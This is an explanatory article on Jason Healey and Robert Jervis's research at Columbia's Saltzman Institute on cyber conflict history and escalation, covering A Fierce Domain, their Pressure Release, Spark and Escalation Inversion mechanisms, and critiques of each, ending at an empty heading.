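# The cyber conflict research of Jason Healey and Robert Jervis at Columbia's Saltzman Institute

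## The researchers and their history of cyber conflict

Cyber conflict is the hostile use of computer networks by states or groups for political ends. It includes spying, sabotage and flooding websites with junk traffic, and most of it falls well short of war. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, two scholars at Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, spent several years studying whether such conflict makes war between states more or less likely. Healey came to the subject as a practitioner and had already edited a history of it, *A Fierce Domain* (2013). Jervis had studied nuclear weapons and how leaders misread one another.

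A few terms recur in their work. Kinetic force is physical force, such as bombs or missiles, rather than computer code. Armed attack is the legal threshold at which the United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, by threatening punishment or making success look unlikely. In *The Lessons of Cyber Conflict History, So Far…* (Atlantic Council, 2013), a draft of his book's introduction, Healey used "cyber war" only for operations that cross into armed attack. He left most crime out of "cyber conflict" because criminals are after money.

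Thomas Rid, a war scholar at King's College London, defined war even more narrowly in the Brookings Institution's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place, or Will It?* (2013), a debate in which Healey also took part. For Rid, war has to be violent or potentially violent, it has to serve to change an enemy's behaviour, and somebody has to claim it. He argued that code can do violence only through a machine that is capable of violence, such as an aircraft or a power plant. The 2012 sabotage of the oil company Saudi Aramco was highly effective but entirely non-violent. Healey agreed that a war without casualties would be odd, but he thought that states had been fighting through networks since 1986 in ways that mattered for national security, and that somebody should record that history.

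### The institute and the two authors

Dwight Eisenhower sponsored the founding of the Saltzman Institute in 1951, when he was president of Columbia. The institute takes no official position on public policy, so Healey's and Jervis's arguments are their own. Stacie Goddard, a political scientist with a Columbia doctorate, became its director in July 2026, according to Columbia SIPA's *Stacie Goddard Named Director of SIPA's Saltzman Institute* (2026).

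Healey began as a US Air Force intelligence officer. In 1998 he was a founding member of the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, which his Columbia SIPA biography describes as the world's first cyber command. He worked on cyber policy in the White House from 2003 to 2005, handled cyber attacks and crises for the bank Goldman Sachs, and then ran the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He joined Columbia in 2015 and returned to the White House in 2022 to help set up the Office of the National Cyber Director.

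Jervis, who died in December 2021, was one of the best-known international relations scholars of his generation. In *Robert Jervis* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, his former student Rose McDermott credits him with bringing systematic psychology into the field. His *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) dealt with errors such as leaders' assumption that others see events as they do. He also did groundbreaking work on the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in turn, and the risk of war rises although nobody wanted it to. He advised the CIA from the 1970s and spent years criticising American nuclear strategy.

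Jervis followed cyber operations closely, which few people his age did. In his essay for the memorial roundtable *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Healey recalls that in his own first months at Columbia, he knocked on Jervis's door to talk about spirals of escalation. "Ah yes, like Olympic Games," Jervis answered, using the code name of the US-Israeli operation behind Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

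### A Fierce Domain

The book came out in July 2013, two years before Healey moved to Columbia. Harmala's *First-of-its-Kind Cyber History Book to Be Released Tomorrow* (2013) announced it as a joint release by the Atlantic Council and the Cyber Conflict Studies Association. Bookwire's *A Fierce Domain* (2013) lists Karl Grindal as co-editor and describes the book as the result of a two-year study.

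*A Fierce Domain* opens with a narrative history and the lessons Healey draws from it, followed by ten case studies and chapters on how the same years looked from Japan and the United Kingdom. Healey divides the history into three periods, which he calls "realization" (from the 1980s), "takeoff" (from 1998) and "militarization" (from 2003). Across these periods he identifies seven "wake-up calls", events that shocked the people in charge of defence but that, he says, their successors forgot.

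| Wake-up call | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Morris Worm | 1988 | A self-copying program crashed up to a tenth of the internet |
| ELIGIBLE RECEIVER and SOLAR SUNRISE | 1997–98 | A US team playing the enemy broke into defence networks in an exercise; real intruders then got into military computers |
| MOONLIGHT MAZE | 1998 | Intruders, probably Russian, spent a long time taking scientific and technical information from US defence and research bodies |
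| Chinese espionage | 2000s | Intruders stole data from US departments and defence contractors, notably in the TITAN RAIN intrusions |
| Estonia and Georgia | 2007–08 | Attackers flooded Estonian sites during a quarrel with Russia, and hit Georgian ones as Russia invaded |
| BUCKSHOT YANKEE | 2008 | The US military found intruders in classified and unclassified networks, including those of its Central Command |
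| Stuxnet | 2010 | Code damaged the centrifuges in which Iran enriched uranium |

The earliest of the case studies, the Cuckoo's Egg, began with a billing error. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer looking after computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, tried to explain a 75-cent gap in the accounts for computer time and found that someone without a valid account was using the machines. He let the sessions run rather than lock the intruder out, and recorded the keystrokes. Over the following months he watched the intruder use the laboratory's machines to reach military computers, guessing passwords and searching for files on military subjects. The connections were too short to trace, so Stoll invented a set of documents about missile defence and left them where the intruder would find them. The intruder spent long enough reading them for engineers to trace the connection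 to Hanover in West Germany. The hackers there were working for the KGB, the Soviet security service, as The Economist recounted in a review that the Atlantic Council reproduced in *A Quarter Century of State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*.

The intrusion broke nothing and might have gone unnoticed without the 75-cent discrepancy. Yet it already had many features of later cyber conflict: a state paid outsiders to spy for it, the attack was routed through other people's computers, and a civilian noticed before the government did.

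The cyberattacks on Estonia were public from the start. In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, from its site in the capital, Tallinn, over Russian objections, and riots broke out. On the evening of 27 April, junk traffic and junk mail began to flood the websites of the president, the parliament, the police and the political parties. The government's press release page soon became unreachable from abroad. The attackers also targeted newspapers, broadcasters and banks. Much of the traffic came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that anyone can rent. The Infosec Institute puts the number at about a million machines, in countries as far apart as Peru, Egypt and Vietnam. According to Estonian World's *Turning around the 2007 cyber attack*, the most dangerous moment was the attack on Swedbank, the country's leading bank, because customers shut out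 of their accounts might have started a run.

Estonia's computer emergency response team persuaded internet providers around the world to block the attacking machines before their traffic reached the country. A foreign specialist who went to Estonia to help wrote on the website CircleID that the heroes were the internet providers, the banks' security staff and the response team. The attacks continued until late on 10 May, then ebbed. Accounts differ on why. Another CircleID article credits the disconnection of the botnets but also suggests that the attackers' rental contracts had run out, while Estonian World points to a temporary shutdown of Estonia's .ee internet domain.

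After the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, foreign minister Urmas Paet accused the Kremlin of direct involvement. That September the defence minister admitted he had no evidence linking the attacks to the Russian authorities. For such cases Healey proposes a "spectrum of state responsibility", which runs from attacks that a government forbids, through those it ignores or encourages, to those its own forces carry out. An analyst can place Russia somewhere on that scale without knowing which individuals launched the attacks.

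### The conclusions, set against the cases

Healey's first conclusion is that cyber conflict has changed only gradually. He compares it to aerial combat, where a First World War fighter pilot and an F-22 pilot would understand each other's stories even though everything about their aircraft has changed. He supports this by pairing old quotations with newer ones. In 1988 Stoll was astonished by the "almost obsessive persistence of serious penetrators," and in 2010 the security firm Mandiant described a similar "advanced persistent threat." An officer in 1996 and a general in 2009 both compared their work to the first days of flight.

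The pairs are entertaining, but they are better evidence about officials than about conflict, because people can keep using the same phrases while what they describe changes. Healey's own table of the three periods shows capabilities spreading from the United States "and a few others" to "many, many more", and adversaries growing from hackers into national militaries. Espionage looks continuous from Hanover to TITAN RAIN. Stuxnet is harder to fit, since none of the earlier wake-up calls involved code that wrecks machinery. Healey later emphasized much more how far cyber conflict had intensified.

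Healey's claim that this history has been neglected is better supported, though the evidence is anecdotal. When he searched an official Air Force history site for "cyber" in July 2012, he found four documents and one video. Army Cyber Command was teaching that the main threat before 2007 had been "noise" on networks. Many of the pioneers he interviewed had never been asked about their experience.

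Healey's next conclusion is that officials and commentators have exaggerated the danger of disruptive attacks and underrated the damage from intrusions, especially espionage. Americans had been worrying about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" for twenty of the seventy years since the real one. Yet as of 2013 there was no known death from a cyber attack and little sign that disruption had reduced any country's output. Attacks had been widespread or lasting, but never both. The cases support this well. The Morris Worm and the traffic floods in Estonia spread widely but were soon over. Stuxnet's designers tailored it so closely to one plant that, as Rid pointed out, it did nothing on the other systems it infected. Healey cautioned in a footnote that the pattern would probably change as countries put more physical infrastructure, such as power grids, online.

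He also holds that the more a cyber conflict matters strategically, the more it resembles conflict on land, at sea and in the air. It lasts for weeks, months or years, although generals may talk about the "speed of light". It grows out of a quarrel that everyone can see, so defenders get warning and can usually tell which state is responsible. Estonia partly fits this pattern. The quarrel over the statue gave warning and made Russia the obvious suspect, but that was not enough for the defence minister. The rule also fits disruption far better than espionage such as MOONLIGHT MAZE, which began without a crisis.

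Healey sees one big difference between cyber conflict and conflict in other domains, which is that companies and volunteers do most of the defending, with governments "on the side". Estonia is his best example, although even there the state had prepared by signing a cooperation agreement with some of the largest private companies shortly before the 2007 cyberattacks.

Healey's conclusion with the most bearing on war is that the most capable states, including the United States, China and Russia, had spied on and sabotaged others freely but had stayed well below full-scale strategic cyber warfare. He argues that this restraint created a de facto norm, a rule that exists because states behave as if it did. He compares this to the Cold War, when nuclear weapons did not prevent wars in Korea or Vietnam but limited how far either superpower would escalate. On this reading, cyber deterrence had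 been working for years while theorists doubted that it could.

The absence of serious attacks is weak evidence of deliberate restraint. States may have feared retaliation, but they may also have lacked the means or seen nothing to gain, and the record would look the same in all three cases. Healey himself provides part of the rival explanation when he observes that adversaries rarely had both the capability and the intent to do serious damage. In a case study of Estonia, the NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, judges that the attackers could have done significantly more harm had they wished. This offers some support for deliberate restraint, but it is only one case, involving a small country.

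The selection of incidents also limits the history. Five of the seven wake-up calls mainly concern attacks on American networks or tests of them, and only Stuxnet is an American attack on another country. Secrecy explains much of this. Healey later wrote, in his essay for the Jervis roundtable, that the United States "classifies the punches it throws but shouts loudly about those it takes". Such a record can refute sweeping claims, such as that cyber conflicts are over in an instant or that teenagers in basements can bring down a country, but it is a poor guide to how often states attack or who started a given exchange. Healey's *The Lessons of Cyber Conflict History, So Far…*, an earlier draft of the introduction, describes the lessons as "lagging indicators" that cannot predict the future accurately.

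### Reception

The Economist reviewed *A Fierce Domain* in June 2013, praising its "gripping accounts" and taking its main message to be that policymakers should be less secretive and more humble. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, welcomed the book as a step towards the "big ideas" that American cyber policy lacked, in an endorsement quoted by the Pritzker Military Museum & Library. Toomas Ilves, president of Estonia during the 2007 attacks, recommended it to diplomats and generals. Such endorsements are little evidence of whether the book is right.

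The book's publishers intended it as a textbook for graduate classes, and at least one student reviewed it to meet a graduation requirement. The student's *Book Review* (2014) praises the spectrum of state responsibility and the extensive notes but criticizes the book for repeating the same anecdotes.

At the Brookings debate, Ian Wallace, a former British defence official, said he loved both Healey's and Rid's books. But he told Rid that the absence of cyber war in the past did not guarantee its absence in the future, because automation was spreading and a state might one day think its survival was at stake. That doubt also applies to Healey's lessons. Rid objected to the word "domain" in Healey's title. He said that calling cyberspace a "domain" of warfare was a powerful argument for funding and separated military specialists from the people who understood the systems under attack. Healey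 kept the word but shared some of Rid's concern. He argued that by treating the internet mainly as a place to fight, the US government had let the military and intelligence agencies at Fort Meade set its policy.

### The Minerva project on the "dynamics" of cyber conflict

*A Fierce Domain* left open which of its lessons would last. Healey and Jervis took up a version of that problem at Columbia, with three years of funding from the Minerva Initiative, the US Defense Department's social science programme. They studied the "dynamics" of cyber conflict, meaning everything people believe about how it works, true or not, such as that attackers have the advantage or that cyberspace has no clear borders. In an August 2019 brochure, *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict*, they complained that strategists and academics were picking the few dynamics that suited them and ignoring the rest. They listed dozens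 in a table, sorted into three classes.

- Fixed dynamics are like physics, and states can only accept them. Network speed is the example they give.
- Flexible dynamics are just as fundamental but can shift with technology or with adversaries' decisions. Working out who was behind an attack used to be very hard and has become far easier.
- Derivative dynamics follow from others. Attacks are hard to deter partly because states can carry them out covertly and victims struggle to attribute them. Some derivative dynamics are self-imposed, such as heavy classification, and some depend on what an adversary chooses to do and "may change overnight".

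This sorting shows where an argument from history is weakest. A lesson that rests on network speed should hold for as long as there are networks. The de facto norm against strategic attack looks much more like the last kind of lesson, which depends on adversaries' choices. If so, twenty-five years of restraint would be weak evidence about the next crisis. Healey and Jervis put the possibility that cyber conflict will spill over into kinetic conflict in the same group.

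The full catalogue was about 15,000 words long and nearly ready in the autumn of 2020. Healey wanted to settle one more detail, the conditions under which attackers or defenders have the advantage. That took another year, and Jervis died before the paper was published. The paper he and Healey did publish in his lifetime, in 2020, covered a single entry in the table, the danger of escalation. In it they examined when cyber operations calm a dispute and when they inflame it.

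## Cyber conflict in calm times: an outlet for tension or a cause of crises

Scholars have mostly split into two camps over whether cyber operations lead to war. Pessimists point to increasingly bold attacks, from Stuxnet to NotPetya, the Russian program that wrecked computers around the world in 2017. Optimists reply that no state has ever answered another state's cyber attack with bombs. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Jervis placed themselves among the pessimists but thought each camp was partly right. Their idea, which they called situational cyber stability, is that the same kind of operation may calm one dispute and inflame another, depending on how close the states already are to war.

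Healey and Jervis used "stability" in a fairly technical sense that Jervis had worked out in an earlier book, *System Effects*. A system is stable when a push in one direction triggers forces that push it back (negative feedback), and unstable when the push leads to more movement in the same direction (positive feedback). Cold War strategists applied the idea to both arms races and crises. Arms-race stability meant that when one side built weapons, the other had reason to build fewer or less dangerous ones. Crisis stability meant that one side's moves during a crisis gave the other less reason to start a war. Vulnerable weapons reduced crisis stability because they gave the other side a reason to attack.

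Healey and Jervis adapted their definition of escalation from one used by Martin Libicki, a veteran analyst of cyberwar. Under Libicki's definition, a conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope, it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, and one incident is a response to another. Healey and Jervis dropped the third condition because, they argued, governments rarely reason "you did A, so we will do X". Instead, a government catches a rival doing A and B, suspects it of C, and decides to do X and Y and stop holding back on Z. Individual acts then have no matching reprisals, but the escalation is clear over many years.

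That is a realistic picture of how governments lose patience. But feedback means that one side's actions provoke the other's. If nobody has to show this, a rising trend could be positive feedback or just two states growing more active for their own reasons. The problem matters most for intensification, the worsening of conflict inside cyberspace, where Healey and Jervis rely on a long trend. It matters less for escalation into kinetic force, since a missile strike in reply to a cyber attack would be hard to miss.

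Their framework has four mechanisms, only one of which lowers the risk of war.

| Mechanism | Conditions | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure Release | Relative peace, or both sides strongly want to limit the conflict | States use cyber operations instead of force | Stabilizing |
| Spark | Tension between states in cyberspace | Worsening cyber conflict causes a geopolitical crisis | Destabilizing |
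| Pull Out the Big Guns | Frequent crises with other causes | The threat of war leads states to make bolder cyber attacks | Destabilizing |
| Escalation Inversion | Acute crisis | Cyber operations come before war or hasten it | Destabilizing |

### Pressure Release

A leader who has to do something can use cyber operations instead of force, because they rarely kill anyone, their effects are often temporary, and they can be covert. Healey and Jervis's main example is from June 2019, when Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. Donald Trump called off air strikes on Iran at the last minute, worried that they might kill about 150 people and widen the conflict. He let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead, expecting correctly that Iran would not respond violently. In September 2020 the New York Times reported that Iran's supreme leader was blocking any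 large, direct retaliation against the United States and allowing only cyber activity.

Trump had not always seen cyber operations as the safe choice. Earlier in his presidency, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, he told his homeland security adviser that "you and your cyber" would get him into a war.

In June 2019, Trump chose a cyber operation against Iran instead of bombing, as Pressure Release predicts. It is harder to say whether the operation itself calmed anything, since Iran might have stayed just as quiet if he had done nothing. June 2019 was also not a calm time. The case fits the framework only because both sides wanted to limit the conflict, and the best evidence that they wanted to is that they did limit it. To be useful in the next crisis, the theory would need a way to tell beforehand which states want to limit a conflict.

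Other scholars explain the restraint by what cyber operations are for. Joshua Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, wrote after a year as scholar-in-residence at the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. He argued that most cyber activity belongs to an intelligence contest, in which rivals do five things:

- race to collect more and better information
- exploit it to improve their position
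- covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances
- sabotage each other's capabilities
- put assets in place for collecting intelligence if a conflict comes.

States have long tolerated one another's spying and covert campaigns, sometimes as a safer substitute for war, and Rovner argues that they treat hacking in much the same way.

Erica Borghard, an affiliate of the Saltzman Institute, and Shawn Lonergan put more emphasis on the limits of the tools. In a 2019 article they called cyber operations "imperfect tools of escalation". A state may not have the right capability ready in a sudden crisis. If it does, the effects are uncertain and often small, and using the capability shows the victim which vulnerability to fix. The victim has few kinetic responses that would seem appropriate. These reasons explain well why a government would hesitate to escalate with a cyber attack,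 but less well why it would show restraint after suffering a successful one.

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness have tried to measure the restraint. They keep a dataset of cyber operations between rival states, and in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen used it to count 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. The victim retaliated in cyberspace within a year in 89 cases, about a third. In 54 of those, the response was low-level, such as defacing a website. Twenty-five of the other 35 involved American counter-attacks on Russian and Chinese hackers who kept coming back. No response scored above 6 on a scale where 7 to 10 means sustained national damage and deaths. Retaliation was usually no more severe than the original attack.

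These numbers are good evidence against a fast spiral, in which every attack draws a worse one, but weaker evidence against the slow spiral that Healey and Jervis have in mind. The dataset pairs an operation with a response only within twelve months, so it would mostly miss a government that tolerates intrusions for five years and then permanently loosens its rules. Secrecy can also hide the link between an attack and its reprisal. Healey and Jervis mention reports that in 2018 Trump gave the CIA more freedom to attack Iranian infrastructure and to leak hacked material from Iran and Russia. Later Iranian or Russian attacks may have been reprisals, but an analyst working from public sources would record them as unprovoked.

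In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, Michael Fischerkeller (2021) searched the disputes in the dataset for crises in the usual scholarly sense: a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened chance of fighting. He found none. Fischerkeller is one of the theorists behind persistent engagement, the US approach that Healey has criticized, which makes his agreement with Healey on this point more persuasive. In an exchange published as *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (Gambrill and Schroeder, 2022), he accepted that the record supports non-escalation in day-to-day competition but said there was no evidence for it in militarized crises.

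Valeriano and Jensen have used an experiment to study crises. For *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, they gave 400 people, about half of them students and a quarter from the military, briefing papers on a confrontation between two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple. Half of the participants could choose cyber responses, and half of each group had reason to think the rival was already using cyber operations. Only 20 of the 400 wanted to escalate, and having cyber options made no clear difference to that number. When the rival seemed inactive in cyberspace, 57 out of 100 participants with cyber options preferred to de-escalate, compared with 28 out of 100 without them. When the rival seemed active, there was little difference (41 with cyber options and 44 without).

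Fischerkeller had already objected to the design of this research, as Jensen and Valeriano summarized it in 2019. Participants said whether they wanted to de-escalate before they saw any possible responses, and the researchers decided which cyber options counted as de-escalatory. They did not test how the other side would interpret those options. The last objection seems the most serious. People who want to avoid a war may well choose a cyber operation, but whether it helps depends on how the target interprets it.

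In *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, Erica Lonergan (2022), formerly Borghard, argued that cyber operations had done little to widen conflicts, even between bitter enemies. North Korea is technically still at war with South Korea and has launched at least four major cyber attacks on it, including one in 2013 that disrupted banks and broadcasters across the country. Yet among hundreds of incidents between rivals, Lonergan found no case in which a cyber attack set off a war. The link looks weak even during wars. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2017) compared cyber attacks with physical violence in Ukraine and Syria. Their Syrian data alone included 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence. They found no sign that the cyber attacks and the fighting responded to each other, and each group of hackers seemed to operate in isolation.

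Healey and Jervis accept nearly all of this, but they argue that it holds "only if the next few decades generally resemble the past few".

### Spark

Spark is the possibility that cyber conflict gets bad enough to cause a crisis by itself. Healey and Jervis borrow part of the reasoning from Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, which applies the security dilemma to hacking. One state breaks into a rival's networks to see what the rival's hackers are planning. The rival discovers the intruders, cannot tell whether they are spying or preparing an attack, and responds with more intrusive spying of its own. Escalating is easier than backing down, and a state may eventually go too far because it expects no punishment or misjudges what the victim will tolerate.

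This danger is growing only if cyber conflict is getting worse. Healey and Jervis compare four dates, each ten years apart, to argue that it is.

| Date | Central US military cyber force | Incidents they cite |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | None | The Cuckoo's Egg, the Morris Worm |
| 1998 | About 25 people | A large online theft from Citibank, SOLAR SUNRISE, MOONLIGHT MAZE |
| 2008 | Over 900 (by 2011) | Estonia, BUCKSHOT YANKEE, Chinese theft of intellectual property |
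| 2018 | At least 6,200 | Stuxnet, Iranian attacks on US banks, North Korea's attack on Sony, Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the Winter Olympics |

Healey was one of the 25. By 2018 Iran, China, Britain, France, Germany, Vietnam and others had also set up cyber commands. The paper misdates the 2007 Estonia attack to 2008, but this doesn't affect its argument. Healey and Jervis gave the right year when they adapted the paper for the Atlantic Council.

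The staff numbers are not directly comparable. The 25 people in 1998 worked only on defence, the 900 in 2011 covered both offence and defence, and the 6,200 in 2018 were Cyber Command's operational element alone. The 1998 figure also leaves out an Air Force combat unit that already had 93 members, and the zero for 1988 leaves out small groups in the Defense Department planning and conducting offensive operations. Some of the growth is therefore reorganization, but the increase is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

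A bigger difficulty is that headcounts measure capacity. Libicki's yardstick was the number of troops "committed to the fight", but a government can hire thousands of specialists without committing them to anything. The same problem affects another study that Healey and Jervis cite, in which Jensen, Valeriano and Maness found strong growth in the *latent* cyber power of Russia and China between 2001 and 2014. Healey and Jervis would answer that states use cyber forces all the time, unlike missiles in a silo. That is probably right, but then the evidence of hostility is how states use these forces, and staff numbers add little to it. Staff numbers do show an arms race, but that is a different kind of instability from the kind that starts wars.

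The incidents are better evidence. Nothing in the 1988 row damaged machinery or cut off electricity, and by 2018 states had done both. Four dates are enough to show a rise that large, but not whether it has been steady or whether anything has ever slowed it. In 2015, for example, the United States and China agreed to limit hacking for economic gain. If that agreement worked for two or three years, comparing 2008 with 2018 would not show it. Healey and Jervis called this an initial analysis and said a full one would need its own paper.

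Healey and Jervis addressed three criticisms of their argument, including the complaint that few of the incidents were provably retaliation. They replied that incidents had repeatedly led governments to build new organizations and adopt bolder strategies. Three generations of American cyber defence organizations were created this way. Iran's hackers had concentrated almost entirely on dissidents until Stuxnet, after which Iran raced to build up its capabilities. An American general said at the time that the attack had "generated [a] reaction". This reply partly restores the causal link that Healey and Jervis had dropped from Libicki's definition.

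Healey and Jervis replied to the complaint that most attacks crossed no declared red line. They argued that governments often discover their red lines after an attack. Iran had never explicitly forbidden other states to destroy its centrifuges with a cyberattack, but it would be strange to conclude that it had no grounds to object.

The hardest criticism to answer is that attacks have multiplied simply because there are more computers to attack and societies depend on them more. One of Healey and Jervis's two replies is that participants in these incidents keep denouncing their opponents' audacity, which suggests that they are reacting to behaviour rather than technology. This reply is weak because officials who want larger budgets have good reason to talk that way, and Healey himself has complained that American officials leave out their own country's attacks.

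Their other reply, that attacks became more aggressive even where the technique stayed the same, is much better. In 2008 Chinese hackers, and possibly Russian ones, broke into the Obama and McCain campaigns and quietly read what they found. In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic side using methods that would not have been advanced in 1998, then released them to influence the election. This is only one comparison, though, and the main culprit was China in 2008 and Russia in 2016, so some of the difference may come from the two governments having different aims.

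The 2016 operation is also their best example of how cyber conflict might spark a crisis. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin decided to interfere in the election partly because he was convinced that the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. American cyber operators later disrupted the Russian "troll farm" that had spread propaganda. Each side thought it was responding to the other. But the exchange ended there, with neither side using force, so the case is much stronger evidence that cyber conflict can intensify than that such intensification can lead to war.

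Healey and Jervis offer unconvinced readers a softer version of the claim, that cyber conflict is *possibly* intensifying or might do so in future. Few people would dispute this, but it gives governments much less reason to change what they are doing.

### The record since 2020

Healey returned to the question in March 2025 in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, written with Virpratap Vikram Singh, a former colleague at Columbia. They found the same pattern as before, in which conflict had kept intensifying inside cyberspace but had not yet escalated out of it. They based this on the history of major incidents and offered no new count. *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* (2026), a working paper, compares datasets of cyber incidents and armed conflict, country by country, to look for patterns in time and place. Such comparisons could help, but even if cyber attacks and violence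 rose together, that would not show which caused which.

Israel's air strike in May 2019 on a building that housed Hamas hackers came closest to an exception. Healey and Jervis call it the main publicly known case of a kinetic response to cyber attacks. They do not count it against the rule, because Hamas is not a state and the Israelis gave a warning, so the building was empty. The strike also came during an already violent conflict. Still, it shows that a government can regard hackers as a fair target for bombs, and that the power of the states behind them has probably protected state hackers so far.

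Healey and Singh suggest a way to reconcile Pressure Release with Spark, using what engineers call gain, the ratio of a system's response to the stimulus. If each response to a hostile act is half as strong as the last, the quarrel dies down, but if each is a fifth stronger, it grows until something stops it. Healey and Singh think that gain has been high inside cyberspace, where attacks have led to worse attacks, and low between cyberspace and the physical world. Both mechanisms could therefore have operated for decades without contradiction. Delay makes the pattern hard to see, since a state may take months to discover an intrusion and longer to respond, and by then the other side may not connect the response to the intrusion.

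They do not claim to know whether the second kind of gain will stay low. Better security would help keep it low, and artificial intelligence could lower it by helping defenders find and fix flaws or raise it by helping attackers exploit them. They worry more that the reassuring record comes from a period in which the major cyber powers generally did not settle their differences by war. They expect crises to become more frequent and more intense.

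## The escalation inversion: why a crisis may reverse the effect

Two of the four mechanisms in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* concern acute crises. In "Pull Out the Big Guns", a crisis that began outside cyberspace makes states bolder within it. In the "Escalation Inversion", cyber attacks themselves make war more likely, because each side wants to strike before the fighting starts.

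### A crisis loosens restraint

Healey had worked out the reasoning behind "Pull Out the Big Guns" in a draft with the political scientist Jack Snyder. If restraint in cyberspace was only a by-product of the peace among the major powers since 1991, it will end when that peace ends. A government that fears a great-power war will worry less about whether a cyber weapon will work or whether using it will reveal the vulnerability it exploits, which were two of Borghard and Lonergan's main reasons for expecting restraint. The victim of a bolder attack will also be readier to respond with force because it already expects war.

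This is plausible, but it does not show that cyber attacks cause wars, because a government desperate enough to black out a rival's cities may have been about to bomb them anyway.

### The case for striking first

The Escalation Inversion makes a stronger claim, which rests on four beliefs that leaders might hold in a crisis.

One reason a crisis may reverse the effect is that whoever attacks first has the advantage. Healey's model comes from the 1950s, when US Strategic Air Command wanted to base its nuclear bombers close to the Soviet Union. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned that bombers there would be terrifying and easy to destroy, which gave Moscow a reason to hit them early in any crisis. Healey sees the same combination when American generals boast of their "incredible offensive capability" in cyberspace while American networks remain vulnerable, and the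 greater that capability, the more reason an adversary has to strike first.

Leaders may also believe that their access to an enemy's systems will not last. A break-in works only until the victim notices it or fixes the flaw. James Miller, once the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, co-wrote a 2017 report on US-Russian stability which warned that each side might strike early, while it still seemed able to. Healey and Jervis compare such access to a secret torpedo that works in shallow harbours, which is most useful before the enemy knows about it.

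A cyber strike can also seem low-risk, since it need not kill anyone and its effects may be reversible. The calming record of Pressure Release becomes dangerous in a crisis, because leaders who have learned from it that cyber attacks do not start wars may launch them in situations where they would never fire missiles.

Finally, they may think war is coming anyway. In *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After*, Healey (2022) imagined Russia expecting war with the United States on a Saturday and so launching its cyber attack on Friday. If the Americans reasoned the same way, they might have to start on Thursday. He and Jervis likened this to the mobilization timetables of 1914, when general staffs feared that whichever army mobilized second would lose.

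A small calculation, with invented numbers that are not Healey and Jervis's, shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose a leader thinks that war will come with probability *p*. Striking first gains *G* compared with waiting if war comes, and costs *C* if war would not have come. On average, striking pays when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *G*)

| What the leader believes | C | G | Striking pays if the chance of war exceeds |
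|---|---|---|---|
| Going first helps a little | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Going first helps a lot | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Going first helps a lot and the strike is cheap | 4 | 10 | 0.29 |

The leader has to be nearly certain of war to justify striking in the top row, but a chance of less than one in three is enough in the bottom row. Perishable access raises *G*, because a leader who waits loses the chance to use it. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's readiness to strike also raises the other's estimate of *p*.

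The calculation leaves out some reasons to wait. Hackers who use their access to break something often lose that access and can no longer use it to spy. *C* is also only the leader's guess. If the victim responds with missiles, the true value may be far above 4, and the leader will have started a war by underestimating it.

### Why belief matters more than effect

Healey and Jervis wrote that it was "not terribly relevant" whether cyber attacks could deliver a decisive surprise blow. Leaders act on what they expect, and a failed strike may provoke as much anger as a successful one. Healey and Jervis cited the growth of cyber forces, the effort to protect critical infrastructure and nearly thirty years of talk about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" as evidence that policymakers believe such a blow is possible.

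This shows that governments fear being attacked. It is weaker evidence that any of them expects to win by attacking first, which is the belief the Inversion depends on. The talk may also increase that fear. In the *Texas National Security Review* podcast transcript *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a researcher calls analogies with Pearl Harbor and 9/11 "kind of irresponsible" because they focus attention on worst cases or on events unlikely to happen at all.

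### From doubly to quintuply dangerous

The theory behind the Inversion goes back to Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". He asked when one state's efforts to protect itself are most likely to frighten others into war, and identified two conditions. If states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones, even a cautious neighbour looks like a threat. If attacking is easier than defending, a frightened state cannot make itself safe by waiting behind its defences. Jervis called a world with both conditions "doubly dangerous", since the incentive to strike first could turn a crisis into a war that neither side wanted.

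Healey and Jervis thought that cyberspace was perhaps "quintuply dangerous", for five reasons:

- Attackers, and whoever takes the initiative, seem to have the advantage and perhaps really do.
- It is hard to tell offence from defence, and also from spying, sabotage or preparation for a later attack.
- Getting started is cheap, so many states and groups take part, whereas the Cold War had two main players.
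- States use their capabilities all the time, covertly and with little fear of punishment.
- Even experts do not fully understand the networks, so attacks can spread in unexpected ways, and political leaders understand them less still.

The first two are the 1978 conditions. The others are reasonable additions, but nobody has measured how much danger each one adds. The last, uncertainty about what an attack will do, can lead to accidents, but it can also put a cautious leader off attacking.

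Healey and Jervis added that a system like this may look stable until it reaches a tipping point and changes abruptly. That may be true, but it means that no period of calm, however long, could count as evidence against their theory.

### Five kinds of surprise

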